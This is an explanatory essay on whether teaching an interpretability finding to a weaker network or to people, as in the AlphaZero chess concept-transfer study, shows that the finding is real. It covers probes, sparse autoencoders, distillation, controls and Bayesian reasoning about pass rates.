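# Teachability to a Weaker Learner as a Test of Interpretability Findings

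## What an interpretability finding claims and how a learner could test it

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what trained neural networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure tunes on example data. Engineers design the procedure but do not decide what the network will store in its parameters, so they can read every parameter and still not know what it is for. Interpretability research usually produces claims about the inside of a network, called *findings*. For example, a finding might be that a certain internal pattern marks a chess position in which the king is in danger.

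One way to test an interpretability finding is to teach it to a learner that doesn't already know it, either a weaker network or a person, and see whether the learner does better on new cases. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched for unfamiliar chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level, and kept only the ideas that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. What the learner's improvement proves depends on what the finding claimed.

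### Activations, features and concept vectors

Suppose a bank trains a network to screen loan applications. The network receives details such as the applicant's income, debts, years in the current job and postcode, and returns a probability that the bank should refuse. It has several layers between input and output, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called *activations*. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, but its activations depend on the application.

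A list of numbers is also a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of entries, but suppose that one layer of the loan model has three, and that a particular application produces the activations *h* = (0.5, 2.0, 1.0). A direction in that space is another list of three numbers, say *v* = (0, 0.8, 0.6). The *inner product* of the two, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, measures how far the application lies along the direction:

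*v* · *h* = (0 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 2.0) + (0.6 × 1.0) = 2.2

Another application, with activations (1.5, 0.5, 0), scores only 0.4. Suppose a researcher who has studied the model claims that this direction encodes "debt high relative to income". That property is the *concept*, the direction is the *feature* that represents it inside the model, and the list (0, 0.8, 0.6) is the *concept vector*.

Definitions of these terms vary a little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information recognisable across contexts, even if people have no word for it. Schut and colleagues define it as a "unit of knowledge" that is useful for a task and stripped of irrelevant detail. The survey sets two conditions for a feature. Its activation must predict whether the concept is present, and changing it must change the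 behaviour that goes with the concept. Testing the second condition requires a *causal intervention*, in which the researcher alters an internal part of the network and observes how the output changes. The loan researcher is therefore claiming both that the score rises with the ratio of debt to income and that the later layers use the score to compute the probability of refusal, and the second claim could be false even if the first is true.

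Researchers look for directions because they have a better record than single entries in the list. Individual entries, or neurons, often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so a label for one neuron tends to be wrong much of the time. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the idea that directions represent concepts partly to a discovery about the vectors language models assign to words. Subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as though a single direction stood for gender. But some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which no single direction can capture. Still, most of the findings that researchers have tried to teach are claims about directions or can be put in that form.

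### How researchers propose a feature

Some methods start from a concept the researcher already has in mind. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced one such method, the concept activation vector, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find "striped" inside an image classifier, they ran pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network, then trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups of activations with a flat boundary. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary. They could then measure the share of zebra pictures that would get a higher "zebra" score if their activations moved slightly in the striped direction. Kim and colleagues note that the procedure returns a vector even when the "concept" is a random set of images, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times, and discarded any concept whose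 results were inconsistent.

The simple classifier in this procedure is a kind of *probe*, a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. The results depend heavily on which property they choose. Lee, Canby and colleagues describe a network that other researchers had trained on records of Othello, a board game with black and white pieces. Probes that predicted whether each square was "black" or "white" reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes that predicted "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

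A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it, since a layer can retain information from earlier processing that later computation doesn't use. A flexible enough probe may also succeed by fitting chance patterns in the data. A common control is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. If the difference is small, the first probe's success is weak evidence about the network.

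Probes find only what someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second, separate network that researchers train on the activations of the first. One half, the encoder, turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list *z*, and the other half, the decoder *D*, tries to rebuild *h* from that list. Training minimises

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding *h*. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The result is a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active on any one input. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that directions found this way were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods.

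The directions don't come with names, however. To name one, researchers, now often using another language model, look at the inputs on which it is most active and guess what they have in common. The loan researcher may have noticed that the thirty applications with the highest scores all came from people with large debts and modest incomes, and chosen "debt high relative to income" as the natural description.

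### Plausible and faithful explanations

The thirty top applications combined heavy debt with low income, so they fit three different descriptions of what the direction encodes. Those descriptions imply different rankings of other applicants. Suppose Ana earns 20,000 a year and owes 15,000, Ben earns 60,000 and owes 15,000, and Carla earns 120,000 and owes 60,000. If the direction encodes debt relative to income, Ana should score highest, then Carla, then Ben. If it encodes low income, the order should be Ana, Ben, Carla. If it encodes the size of the debt, Carla should score highest, and Ana and Ben should tie.

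Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, construct a similar case with higher stakes. A network translates English into Spanish, where a doctor has to be either *el doctor* or *la doctora*, and one neuron drives the choice of the masculine form. In the toy training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could encode either "doctor" or "male". If it encodes "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias, whereas if it encodes "male", the model is only passing on a gender that the sentence has already given. Because the training data fit both interpretations, testing them requires an input that separates the two, such as a sentence about a woman who is a doctor. For this reason, Lee, Liu and colleagues want interpretability claims to yield predictions that could turn out false.

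Human judgment is a weak check on an interpretability finding, because people readily accept an explanation that looks sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, cite evidence that even experts put too much trust in explanations that come with no guarantee of accuracy. Interpretability tools can add to this misplaced trust, since some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image produce similar pictures for a trained network and for one with random parameters. Different methods can also give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, observe that interpretability has no agreed test of success, whereas new methods elsewhere in machine learning have to show gains on established benchmarks.

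Much of the later debate relies on Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces its reader and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it and a legal decision depends on it.

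They therefore argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness. Someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also recommend asking how often and where an explanation fails, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because an explanation simplifies and so will fail on some inputs. In practice, researchers rely on indirect measures, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary across tasks and models.

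### Teaching as a test

A teaching test needs a *teacher*, which is the model under study, a *student*, and an *explanation*, which is whatever the student receives in order to learn the finding. The explanation could be a written description, a set of highlighted inputs, or some well-chosen examples. *Prototypes* are examples that researchers choose because they show a concept strongly. For the loan model, these would be applications with very high scores along the researcher's direction. The test measures *teachability*, the amount by which a student who lacked the concept improves on new cases after the lesson.

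When the student is a network, the usual way to teach it is *distillation*: engineers train it to imitate the teacher's outputs. The student copies the teacher's probabilities as well as its final decisions, and so it also receives information about which cases were close. Schut and colleagues measure the mismatch with a standard quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible output *y*, with *p* for the teacher's probability and *q* for the student's, it is

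KL = Σ *p*(*y*) log( *p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*) )

and it equals zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the loan model gives an application an 80% probability of refusal and an untaught student gives it 50%, the divergence is about 0.19 (using natural logarithms). Once training has brought the student to 75%, it is below 0.01. Training repeats such adjustments over many applications.

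A low divergence on the training cases proves little, since the student may have memorised them. Researchers therefore use a *held-out test*, in which they set some cases aside before training and score the student only on these. The student may also improve for reasons unrelated to the finding, so they need its score from before the lesson and preferably a second student to compare it with, who spends equal time on ordinary cases.

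Researchers have built three families of test on this pattern.

| Family | Who learns | What they are given | What they must predict | Is the explanation in view at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student networks | A weaker network | The model's outputs on chosen training cases, sometimes with explanations attached | The model's outputs on held-out cases | No |
| Simulatability | A *simulator*: a person or a language model | An explanation of the model's output, usually with the original input and output | The model's output on a new or altered input | Usually yes; in some designs only during a study phase |
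| Human learning | A person | Worked examples or explanations drawn from the model | The correct answer to new cases, which the examiners may take from the model | No |

The chess experiments on weaker versions of AlphaZero belong to the first family, with prototypes as the only teaching material. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), the student network also receives explanations with its training examples, but not at test time, because they could give away the answers. A test of the same kind would train a small network on the loan model's verdicts for high-scoring applications, then check whether it matches the model's verdicts on new ones.

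*Simulatability* is how much an explanation improves someone's predictions of a model's outputs. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, use a language model as the simulator. It receives a question, the studied model's answer, and a second question about the same passage, and predicts how the studied model will answer the second question. It then predicts again with an explanation of the first answer added, and the explanation's score is the gain in accuracy. Predicting the output on a changed or related input is called *counterfactual simulation*. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), the simulators were people, and in one of the two tests they studied examples first, then made their predictions without looking back at them. For the loan model, a simulator might read that the bank refused Ana because her debt was high relative to her income, then predict the model's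 decision if her income doubled.

Tests of human learning take away the machine's help before measuring performance. Schut and colleagues gave chess grandmasters a set of puzzles, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and then tested them on unseen puzzles built on the same concepts. The goal is to measure *human uplift*, which is how much more people's unaided performance improves with a machine's explanation than without it. In the bank's case, one group of loan officers would study the researcher's finding while another spent the same number of hours on past applications. Both groups would then judge new applicants without the model.

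## The argument from successful teaching to a real finding

Suppose the bank runs its experiment, and the loan officers who studied the high-scoring applications agree with the model on new applicants more often than the comparison group does. This result is evidence that the finding is real, but the claim that a direction encodes "debt high relative to income" contains several smaller claims, and the result supports some of them much better than others.

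### Four senses of "real"

By calling the finding real, the researcher could mean any of the following:

- *Regularity*: the high-scoring applications share a pattern that someone can learn and then recognise in new applications.
- *Representation*: the model's activations carry information about that pattern.
- *Use*: the model relies on that information when it computes the probability of refusal.
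- *Naming*: "debt high relative to income" describes the pattern correctly, and "low income" or "large debt" would not.

A finding can be real in one of these senses and not in another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscience to distinguish representation from use. Neuroscientists can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes amnesic probing, in which researchers delete the information a probe has found in a neural network and check whether the network's behaviour changes. The probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the behaviour depended on that information.

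A researcher could also show that the model uses a direction and still label it wrongly. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the output) from its causal role (the job it does). If the researcher raised an application's score along the direction and the probability of refusal went up, the direction would be causally relevant. But that result would fit the labels "low income" or "large debt" as well as it fit the researcher's own description.

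### The premises of the argument

To get from a successful lesson to the conclusion that the model uses the finding, the researcher needs five premises:

1. The learner improved on new cases.
2. The lesson caused the improvement.
3. The lesson worked because of the finding, and not because of some other property it had.
4. What the learner picked up matches what the teacher holds.
5. The teacher uses it to produce its outputs.

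The premises about the learner and the lesson support the claim that there is a regularity. The claim that the teacher represents it also requires the premise about the match between learner and teacher, and the claim that the teacher uses it requires the last premise as well. None of these premises supports the name given to the finding unless the name was part of the lesson. For example, the grandmasters in the chess experiment saw no labels for the concepts, so their results could not confirm anyone's description of what they had learned.

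Held-out cases sometimes come from the same source as the lesson, which makes them a weak test of whether the learner can generalize. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the language model BERT. Among Quora questions, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, they began with dates, and among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A learner who studied the Quora sentences could do well on further Quora questions without knowing what the neuron responds to on Wikipedia. It is therefore safer to draw the test cases from a different source than the lesson. Lee, Liu and colleagues think interpretability claims in general should hold on inputs unlike the ones that suggested them.

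Showing that the lesson caused the gain is easier. People improve with practice, the second test may be easier than the first, and a network that keeps training will usually get better at something. A comparison learner controls for most of these other causes if both learners take the same test and the lessons are assigned at random.

Showing that the finding caused the student's improvement is harder, because other parts of the lesson could have caused it. The examples usually come with the teacher's answers, and if the teacher is much better than the student, its answers to almost any examples will help. Examples that resemble one another may also be easier to learn from than a random mixture, whatever they have in common. A control for both effects could be adapted from the random-label controls that *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*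 (2026) describes for probes. The experimenter would pick a random direction, collect the examples that score highest along it, add the teacher's answers and teach a second student from them. Only the amount by which the first student improved more than the second would count in favour of the finding. Even this control relies on the assumption that students learn from the visible content of the examples, whereas student networks can sometimes acquire a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits.

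A student can also improve without becoming more like its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured a student network's accuracy on unseen cases separately from how closely its predictions matched the teacher's. They distilled an image classifier into a student of identical design, which therefore had the capacity to copy it perfectly. With a small set of distillation examples, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it could not have been a perfect copy. As they added examples, the match improved and the accuracy fell. Close copying is possible in easier cases. When they distilled a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the student and teacher ended up agreeing on over 99% of test images.

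Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found a similar gap in language models. Distillation raised the average scores of small models by up to 10%, but on mathematical problems a student's score had no statistically significant correlation with its agreement with the teacher. Students with high scores did not always reproduce the teacher's reasoning either. The evidence on reasoning is weaker because it rests on overlap in wording between the two written solutions, which would be low for a student that reasoned identically in different words.

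High agreement can mislead as well. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models that answer 55%, 75% and 95% of cases correctly. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. The middle model agrees more with the strongest because it is right more often than the weakest, not because it learned from the strongest. To test for this, Stanton and colleagues train another student on an independent teacher and check how well it agrees with the original teacher. If it agrees as well as the original teacher's own student does, the agreement comes from general competence. The bank has the same problem, because loan officers who got better at judging applicants would agree more often with any good model.

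The last premise can fail even when the lesson succeeds. Suppose one layer of the loan model retains the applicant's postcode, later layers ignore it, and people in one district happen to have large debts. If a researcher finds the postcode direction and collects the applications that score highest on it, they will come from heavily indebted people, most of whom the model refused. A student network trained on these applications will learn to refuse people with large debts, and will match the model better on new applicants from that district. The lesson caused this improvement even though the model doesn't use the postcode. Intervening on the postcode direction would reveal the mistake, because the refusals would not change.

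### Hard cases

A random direction is a list of random numbers, so it should not count as a discovery about the model. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the ten sentences that scored highest along each of 33 random directions in BERT, and two annotators looked for a pattern in each set. Both found one in 82% of the sets. The figure was 80% for 25 of BERT's own neurons and 14% for 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. The rate for random directions is high partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences that score highest along any direction tend to be similar.

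Bolukbasi and colleagues did not try to teach these patterns to anyone. But if two people can spot a pattern in ten sentences, a learner could probably apply it to more top-scoring sentences from the same collection, and the random direction would then pass a teaching test. This risk may vary between models, since Schut and colleagues write that a random vector in AlphaZero would not improve the student.

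More recent tools have the same weakness. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parameters at or near their random starting values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether researchers could use the features to make precise edits to the model, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomised the language model itself, and autoencoders trained on it could still receive interpretability scores similar to those from a trained model. A random network can preserve structure already in its input, so the patterns may be real regularities of the text. They are also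 represented in the thin sense that anyone can compute them from the activations, but finding them doesn't show what the model has learned to do.

Conversely, a teaching test would reject a mechanism that the model does use if that mechanism only recalls memorised facts. In a 2023 series of posts on how language models recall facts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied a model that could name the sports of 1,500 athletes. By disabling parts of the model, they traced this ability to five layers containing about 50,000 neurons. The mechanism is real in the sense that the model uses it, but a learner can't apply purely memorised facts to new cases. The team's example is that knowing LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does not help anyone work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. A student who studied a thousand of the athletes would do no better on the other five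 hundred than someone who knew only how common each sport was.

Few real cases are as clear-cut. Some athletes' names hint at their sport, and the team compares such tasks to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but speakers must memorise exceptions such as "children". A learner can improve on these tasks only as far as the rule applies. The result also depends on what the examiner asks. A learner who knew which five layers held the athletes' sports could predict that disabling them would impair the model's answers about an athlete who was not in the lesson. That learner would have learned a finding that applies to new cases, even though the facts themselves do not generalise.

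A student can also pass a test with the wrong rule. Suppose the loan model refuses anyone whose debt is more than half their income, but a student concludes that it refuses anyone who earns under 30,000. If the two rules agree on 95% of applicants (all figures here are invented), a student who applied the wrong rule perfectly would match the model 95% of the time. If students mistakenly reverse their own rule's verdict one time in ten, a student with the right rule will match the model on 90% of applicants and a student with the wrong rule on 86%. In a test of 40 applicants, that is a difference of less than two answers, which chance could easily hide. If the examiner used only applicants on whom the rules disagree, the expected scores would be 90% for the right rule and 10% for the wrong one.

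However, the examiner must think of the rival rule before designing such a test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a general problem for the field, which it calls non-identifiability. According to the paper, several incompatible explanations fit the same observations equally well, and researchers choose among them using assumptions they rarely check.

Finally, the learner may already know the concept. A loan officer with twenty years' experience probably already compares debt with income, so the lesson would not raise the officer's score, even if the finding were real in all four senses. Schut and colleagues guard against this by choosing as their student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the test positions. A low starting score does not prove ignorance, though, because the officer might know the idea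 and not think to apply it. A few examples would then serve as a reminder. Schut and colleagues accept that such priming could explain part of the grandmasters' improvement.

These cases lead to different verdicts for the four senses.

| Sense of "real" | Is successful teaching necessary? | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Some learner must be able to learn the pattern, but a particular learner can fail because the lesson was poor or because they knew it already | Yes, if the cases are new and controls rule out other causes of the gain |
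| Representation | No. A network may represent patterns that its student cannot learn | No. The student may learn something in the examples other than what the finding describes |
| Use | No. Models use memorised facts that do not generalise | No. A random direction or an unused postcode can produce a good lesson |
| Naming | No. The description may be correct and already familiar to the learner | No. A rival description may predict nearly the same answers |

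### How far a pass should raise confidence

A test that is neither necessary nor sufficient can still provide evidence. Its strength depends on how much more often real findings pass than false ones do. The *likelihood ratio* is the pass rate of real findings divided by the pass rate of false ones, and Bayes' rule gives the effect of a pass:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

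The numbers that follow are invented. Let "real" mean that the model uses the finding, and suppose that 30% of the findings researchers propose are real in this sense. Suppose also that 60% of real findings pass a teaching test and 40% of false ones do. The probability that a finding is real, given that it passed, is then

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39

Out of 1,000 proposed findings, 180 real ones and 280 false ones would pass. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and most findings that passed would still be false.

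Now suppose that better controls, such as the lesson built from a random direction, cut the pass rate of false findings to 10%. The likelihood ratio rises to 6, and the probability becomes

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

Such controls would be worth having even if they also caused some real findings to fail. If they lowered the pass rate of real findings from 60% to 40%, a pass would still raise the probability that a finding is real to about 63%. Failure is less informative. If 60% of real findings and 10% of spurious ones passed, a finding that failed would still have a 16% chance of being real.

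The starting probability matters just as much. A researcher who searches through thousands of directions and reports the few that teach best starts well below 30%. If only 3% of the candidates were real, a finding that passed the better-controlled test would have a 16% chance of being real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a famous example of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain appeared to respond because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

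In the BERT experiment, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the choice of control. Annotators found patterns for 80% of neurons, compared with 14% for random sentences and 82% for random directions. With random sentences as the control, the likelihood ratio is 5.7, which would raise a starting probability of 0.3 to about 0.71. With random directions, the ratio is just under 1, so the probability barely changes. The samples were small, and spotting a pattern is not the same as learning to apply it. Still, the result is good evidence that a neuron's top sentences have something in common, but no evidence that the neuron is special. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reaches the same conclusion about these figures.

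*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating an analysis on a copy of the network with random parameters, or on a partly trained one, and checking whether the real network's result is clearly different. Researchers could adapt this to teaching by using the randomised copy to choose the examples and the real network to provide the answers. If students learned as much from those examples as from the original prototypes, their success would not be evidence for the finding.

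### Teachability as a definition

All of this treats teaching as evidence for something else, whereas Schut and colleagues treat it as part of what makes something a concept. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they apply that definition by asking whether an agent can pass the concept on to another agent and so help it solve a task. In their everyday example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can pick out beaks on birds. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a concept that transfers successfully is real, because transferring successfully is part of being a concept.

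This definition has a lot in its favor. Being able to apply an idea to new cases is most of what people ordinarily mean by understanding it, and teachers test their students accordingly. The definition also gives researchers a clear reason to discard vectors that fit only one chess position. And it suits the research's purpose, which was to extend what people know about chess. A player who learns a better plan from AlphaZero has gained something even if the researchers misidentified the part of the network it came from.

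If a concept is defined as something teachable, teachability can no longer confirm that something is a concept, just as checking that a man is unmarried can't provide evidence that bachelors are unmarried. The definition also needs to specify a learner. A vector might help one student and not another, and it would be odd for it to become a concept when a cleverer student came along. Requiring only that a concept be teachable to some possible learner would avoid this problem, but then a failed lesson could never show that something isn't a concept.

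More importantly, the definition covers only part of what interpretability researchers claim. Schut and colleagues also say that a particular vector inside AlphaZero represents the concept and that the concept motivates the program's plans. No definition of "concept" can make these claims about representation and use true. It can't establish claims about chess either. Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found in a model at first only suggests hypotheses about the world outside the model, and that those hypotheses need independent tests. A learner's improvement can be evidence on all these questions, but its likelihood ratio is different for each.

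The order of the experiments also affects how much of the argument is circular. Schut and colleagues used the student network to decide which vectors to keep, so the surviving concepts are teachable to that network because they were selected for it. They did not select concepts by whether grandmasters could learn them, so the grandmasters could have failed to improve. Their results therefore provide new information even for someone who accepts the definition.

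## The AlphaZero study: chess concepts taught to a network and to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess without human games, so it may have stored ideas that no human player has had. Schut and colleagues searched its activations for such ideas, tested them on a weaker network, and then taught a few to four of the world's best players. The study first appeared as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), with a long appendix on methods. The 2025 journal version revises some of the numbers and describes the results more cautiously.

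### Finding a vector behind a plan

AlphaZero combines a network with a search. Given a chess position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move, called its *policy*, and an estimate of the likely result. The search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue, concentrating on promising lines. It ends with one preferred line of play and many others that it examined and rejected.

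Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains the preference and that a direction in the activations represents it. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the activations at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ those at the same step of a rejected line. They look for the vector *v* that solves

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

The preferred line must score at least as high along *v* as the rejected line at every step. As in a sparse autoencoder, the ‖*v*‖₁ term pushes most entries to zero, so the vector relies on only a few activations. This applies the study's rule that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant. A second version reverses the inequality to catch plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. As written, both versions have the useless solution *v* = 0, so the code presumably also requires a minimum gap between the two lines'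 scores.

Suppose a layer has only three activations. Over two steps, they are (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 1) on the preferred line, and (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2) on the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) meets the conditions because it gives scores of 2 and 3 on the preferred line and 1 and 1 on the rejected one. The vector (0, 0, −1) depends on a different activation but also meets the conditions, with scores of 0 and −1 on the preferred line and −2 and −2 on the rejected one.

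To narrow the choice of vector, the researchers add rejected lines that branch off from the preferred one at later moves. But one starting position supplies at most a few dozen conditions, while the layers they searched have 16,384 activations each. With so many more unknowns than conditions, some vector will almost always fit, even if it represents nothing meaningful. Schut and colleagues accept that many of their candidates may apply to only one position or repeat what players already know. Finding a vector is therefore very weak evidence of a concept, and the later steps must filter the candidates.

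The method recovers familiar concepts when it has labelled examples. The preprint reports how often a vector fitted to one set of examples also met the conditions on another set. In layer 19, just before the network splits into its policy and its estimate of the result, the rate was 99% for the presence of a given type of piece, 92% for strategic themes such as simplifying the position, and 76% for the quantities that Stockfish, a leading chess program, uses to evaluate positions. The new concepts have no labels, so nobody can check them this way.

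### Teaching the student network

The researchers next find positions for teaching each vector's concept. They run AlphaZero's search on many positions from its own games and check whether the preferred line scores higher along *v* than a rejected one at every step. The positions that pass are the concept's prototypes, which the researchers split randomly into a training set and a test set.

The student is an earlier *checkpoint* of AlphaZero, a copy of the network saved partway through its training. It has to understand chess already, because a few prototypes could not teach the whole game, but it should not know the concept. The measure of what it knows is its overlap with the teacher:

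overlap = (test positions where student and teacher favour the same move) / (all test positions)

Schut and colleagues choose the latest checkpoint whose overlap is below 0.2. They train it to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's move probabilities and its own on the training prototypes, then measure the overlap again on the test prototypes.

The student can do well on the training target and still lose credit in the final score. Suppose the teacher gives one move 45% and another 40%, the student gives them 40% and 45%, and the two agree on everything else. The divergence is only about 0.006, but their top moves differ, so the position counts as a miss. The student also gets full credit for any matching move, regardless of how it arrived at that move.

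A stronger player's moves will probably help a weaker student on almost any material, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They tested every student on both kinds of position, which gives four combinations of training and test sets.

| Student trained on | Tested on new prototypes of the concept | Tested on random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of the concept | Largest improvement | Smaller improvement, but larger than random training produced |
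| Random positions | Significantly smaller improvement | Significantly smaller improvement |

The prototypes clearly made better lessons. However, they made better lessons even for random positions, where students trained on random positions should have had the advantage. Part of the benefit must therefore be general improvement at chess. To isolate the part that belongs to the concept, one would subtract the general benefit:

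concept-specific gain = (CC − RC) − (CR − RR)

The first letter stands for the training material and the second for the test material, where C means the concept and R means random positions. The study reports learning curves for individual concepts and does not summarize them with this figure.

The preprint includes a partial test of whether students learn something more specific than general chess skill. The researchers drew a graph linking concepts that tend to appear in the same positions, trained a student on one concept, and tested it on linked and unlinked ones. After subtracting the scores of a student trained on random material, they found significantly more improvement on the linked concepts. This is reasonable evidence of more specific learning. But because the graph links concepts that appear in the same positions, the students may simply have done better on boards that resembled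 the ones they had studied.

The students also learned quickly. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. Much of that speed probably comes from the students being given good moves, which a program learning by self-play has to discover.

### Would a random vector teach nothing?

Schut and colleagues' results do not support their strong claim that a random vector in place of *v* "would lead to no improvement". In the journal version, the comparison students learned from randomly sampled positions, with no random vector involved, and they did improve, though by less.

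In the appendix to the preprint, the researchers describe the comparison differently. They fill a vector with random numbers, use it to pick prototypes, and train a student on AlphaZero's move probabilities for those positions. This is very close to the control needed in light of the random directions in BERT. But they also write that the resulting prototypes are "still informative as they are paired with AZ's policy". The students in the comparison learned something, whichever version the published curves show.

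The evidence supports a weaker claim, that chess positions selected with a concept vector teach better than positions selected at random. To judge how much better, a reader would need to know what proportion of random vectors would have passed the study's selection process. If that proportion were as high as it was for the candidate vectors, a reader could learn nothing about a vector from the fact that it passed.

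Even if *v* clearly beat random vectors, what the student learned could differ from what was found in AlphaZero, because *v* only selects the training positions. The student learns from AlphaZero's move probabilities in those positions, and it could learn to match them without representing anything like *v*. A vector can select useful examples even if the model doesn't use it, as the postcode direction in the bank's model shows.

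The student was an earlier version of the teacher AlphaZero, with the same design and partway through the same training, so its success doesn't show that a different kind of learner could learn the same concept. Because the two networks' weights share a history, the student might also acquire things that are not visible in the positions.

### How the filters cut down the candidates

The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors, and a novelty test then removed 27.1% of the remainder. Of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first step and about 17 would pass both.

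The requirements for passing the first filter are unclear. Both versions of the paper attribute the 97.6% rejection rate to the rule for choosing a student, and neither main text gives the amount by which a student had to improve. The filter mainly selected for difficulty if most candidates failed because no suitable checkpoint had an overlap below 0.2, and for teachability if they failed because students did not improve. In the second case, the survivors' test scores are partly luck, because a concept was more likely to survive if its test set happened to be easy for the trained student. A fair estimate of what a concept teaches would require a fresh set of positions.

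The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers passed 17,184 positions of each kind through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857, although the boards themselves were no more varied (728 against 730). They took this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack, and then scored each concept vector separately:

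novelty = (error in rebuilding *v* from human-game directions) − (error in rebuilding *v* from AlphaZero-game directions)

They repeated the calculation with different numbers of directions and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error every time.

A positive score is weak evidence that an idea is new to people. The score is based on how AlphaZero represents two collections of games, and a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in play. The vectors also come from AlphaZero's own games, which probably biases the score upward. As another safeguard, the researchers searched only positions where the finished program disagreed with a version rated 75 points lower. This makes it likely that AlphaZero learned the relevant moves late in training, but it is little evidence of whether people already knew them.

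### Does AlphaZero use these directions?

A network can represent a concept without using it, and Schut and colleagues recognised this in the preprint. They tested for use with a causal intervention they call concept amplification, in which they push the activations *z* towards a concept vector and see whether AlphaZero's moves change:

*z*′ = (1 − α)*z* + αβ(‖*z*‖ / ‖*v*‖)*v*

Here α controls how far the activations move and β controls the size of the part added along *v*. The researchers used puzzles from the Strategic Test Suite, which has 100 positions for each theme. AlphaZero's policy solved more of the puzzles when they amplified the concept that matched the theme, and the vectors that had done best in the earlier checks helped most.

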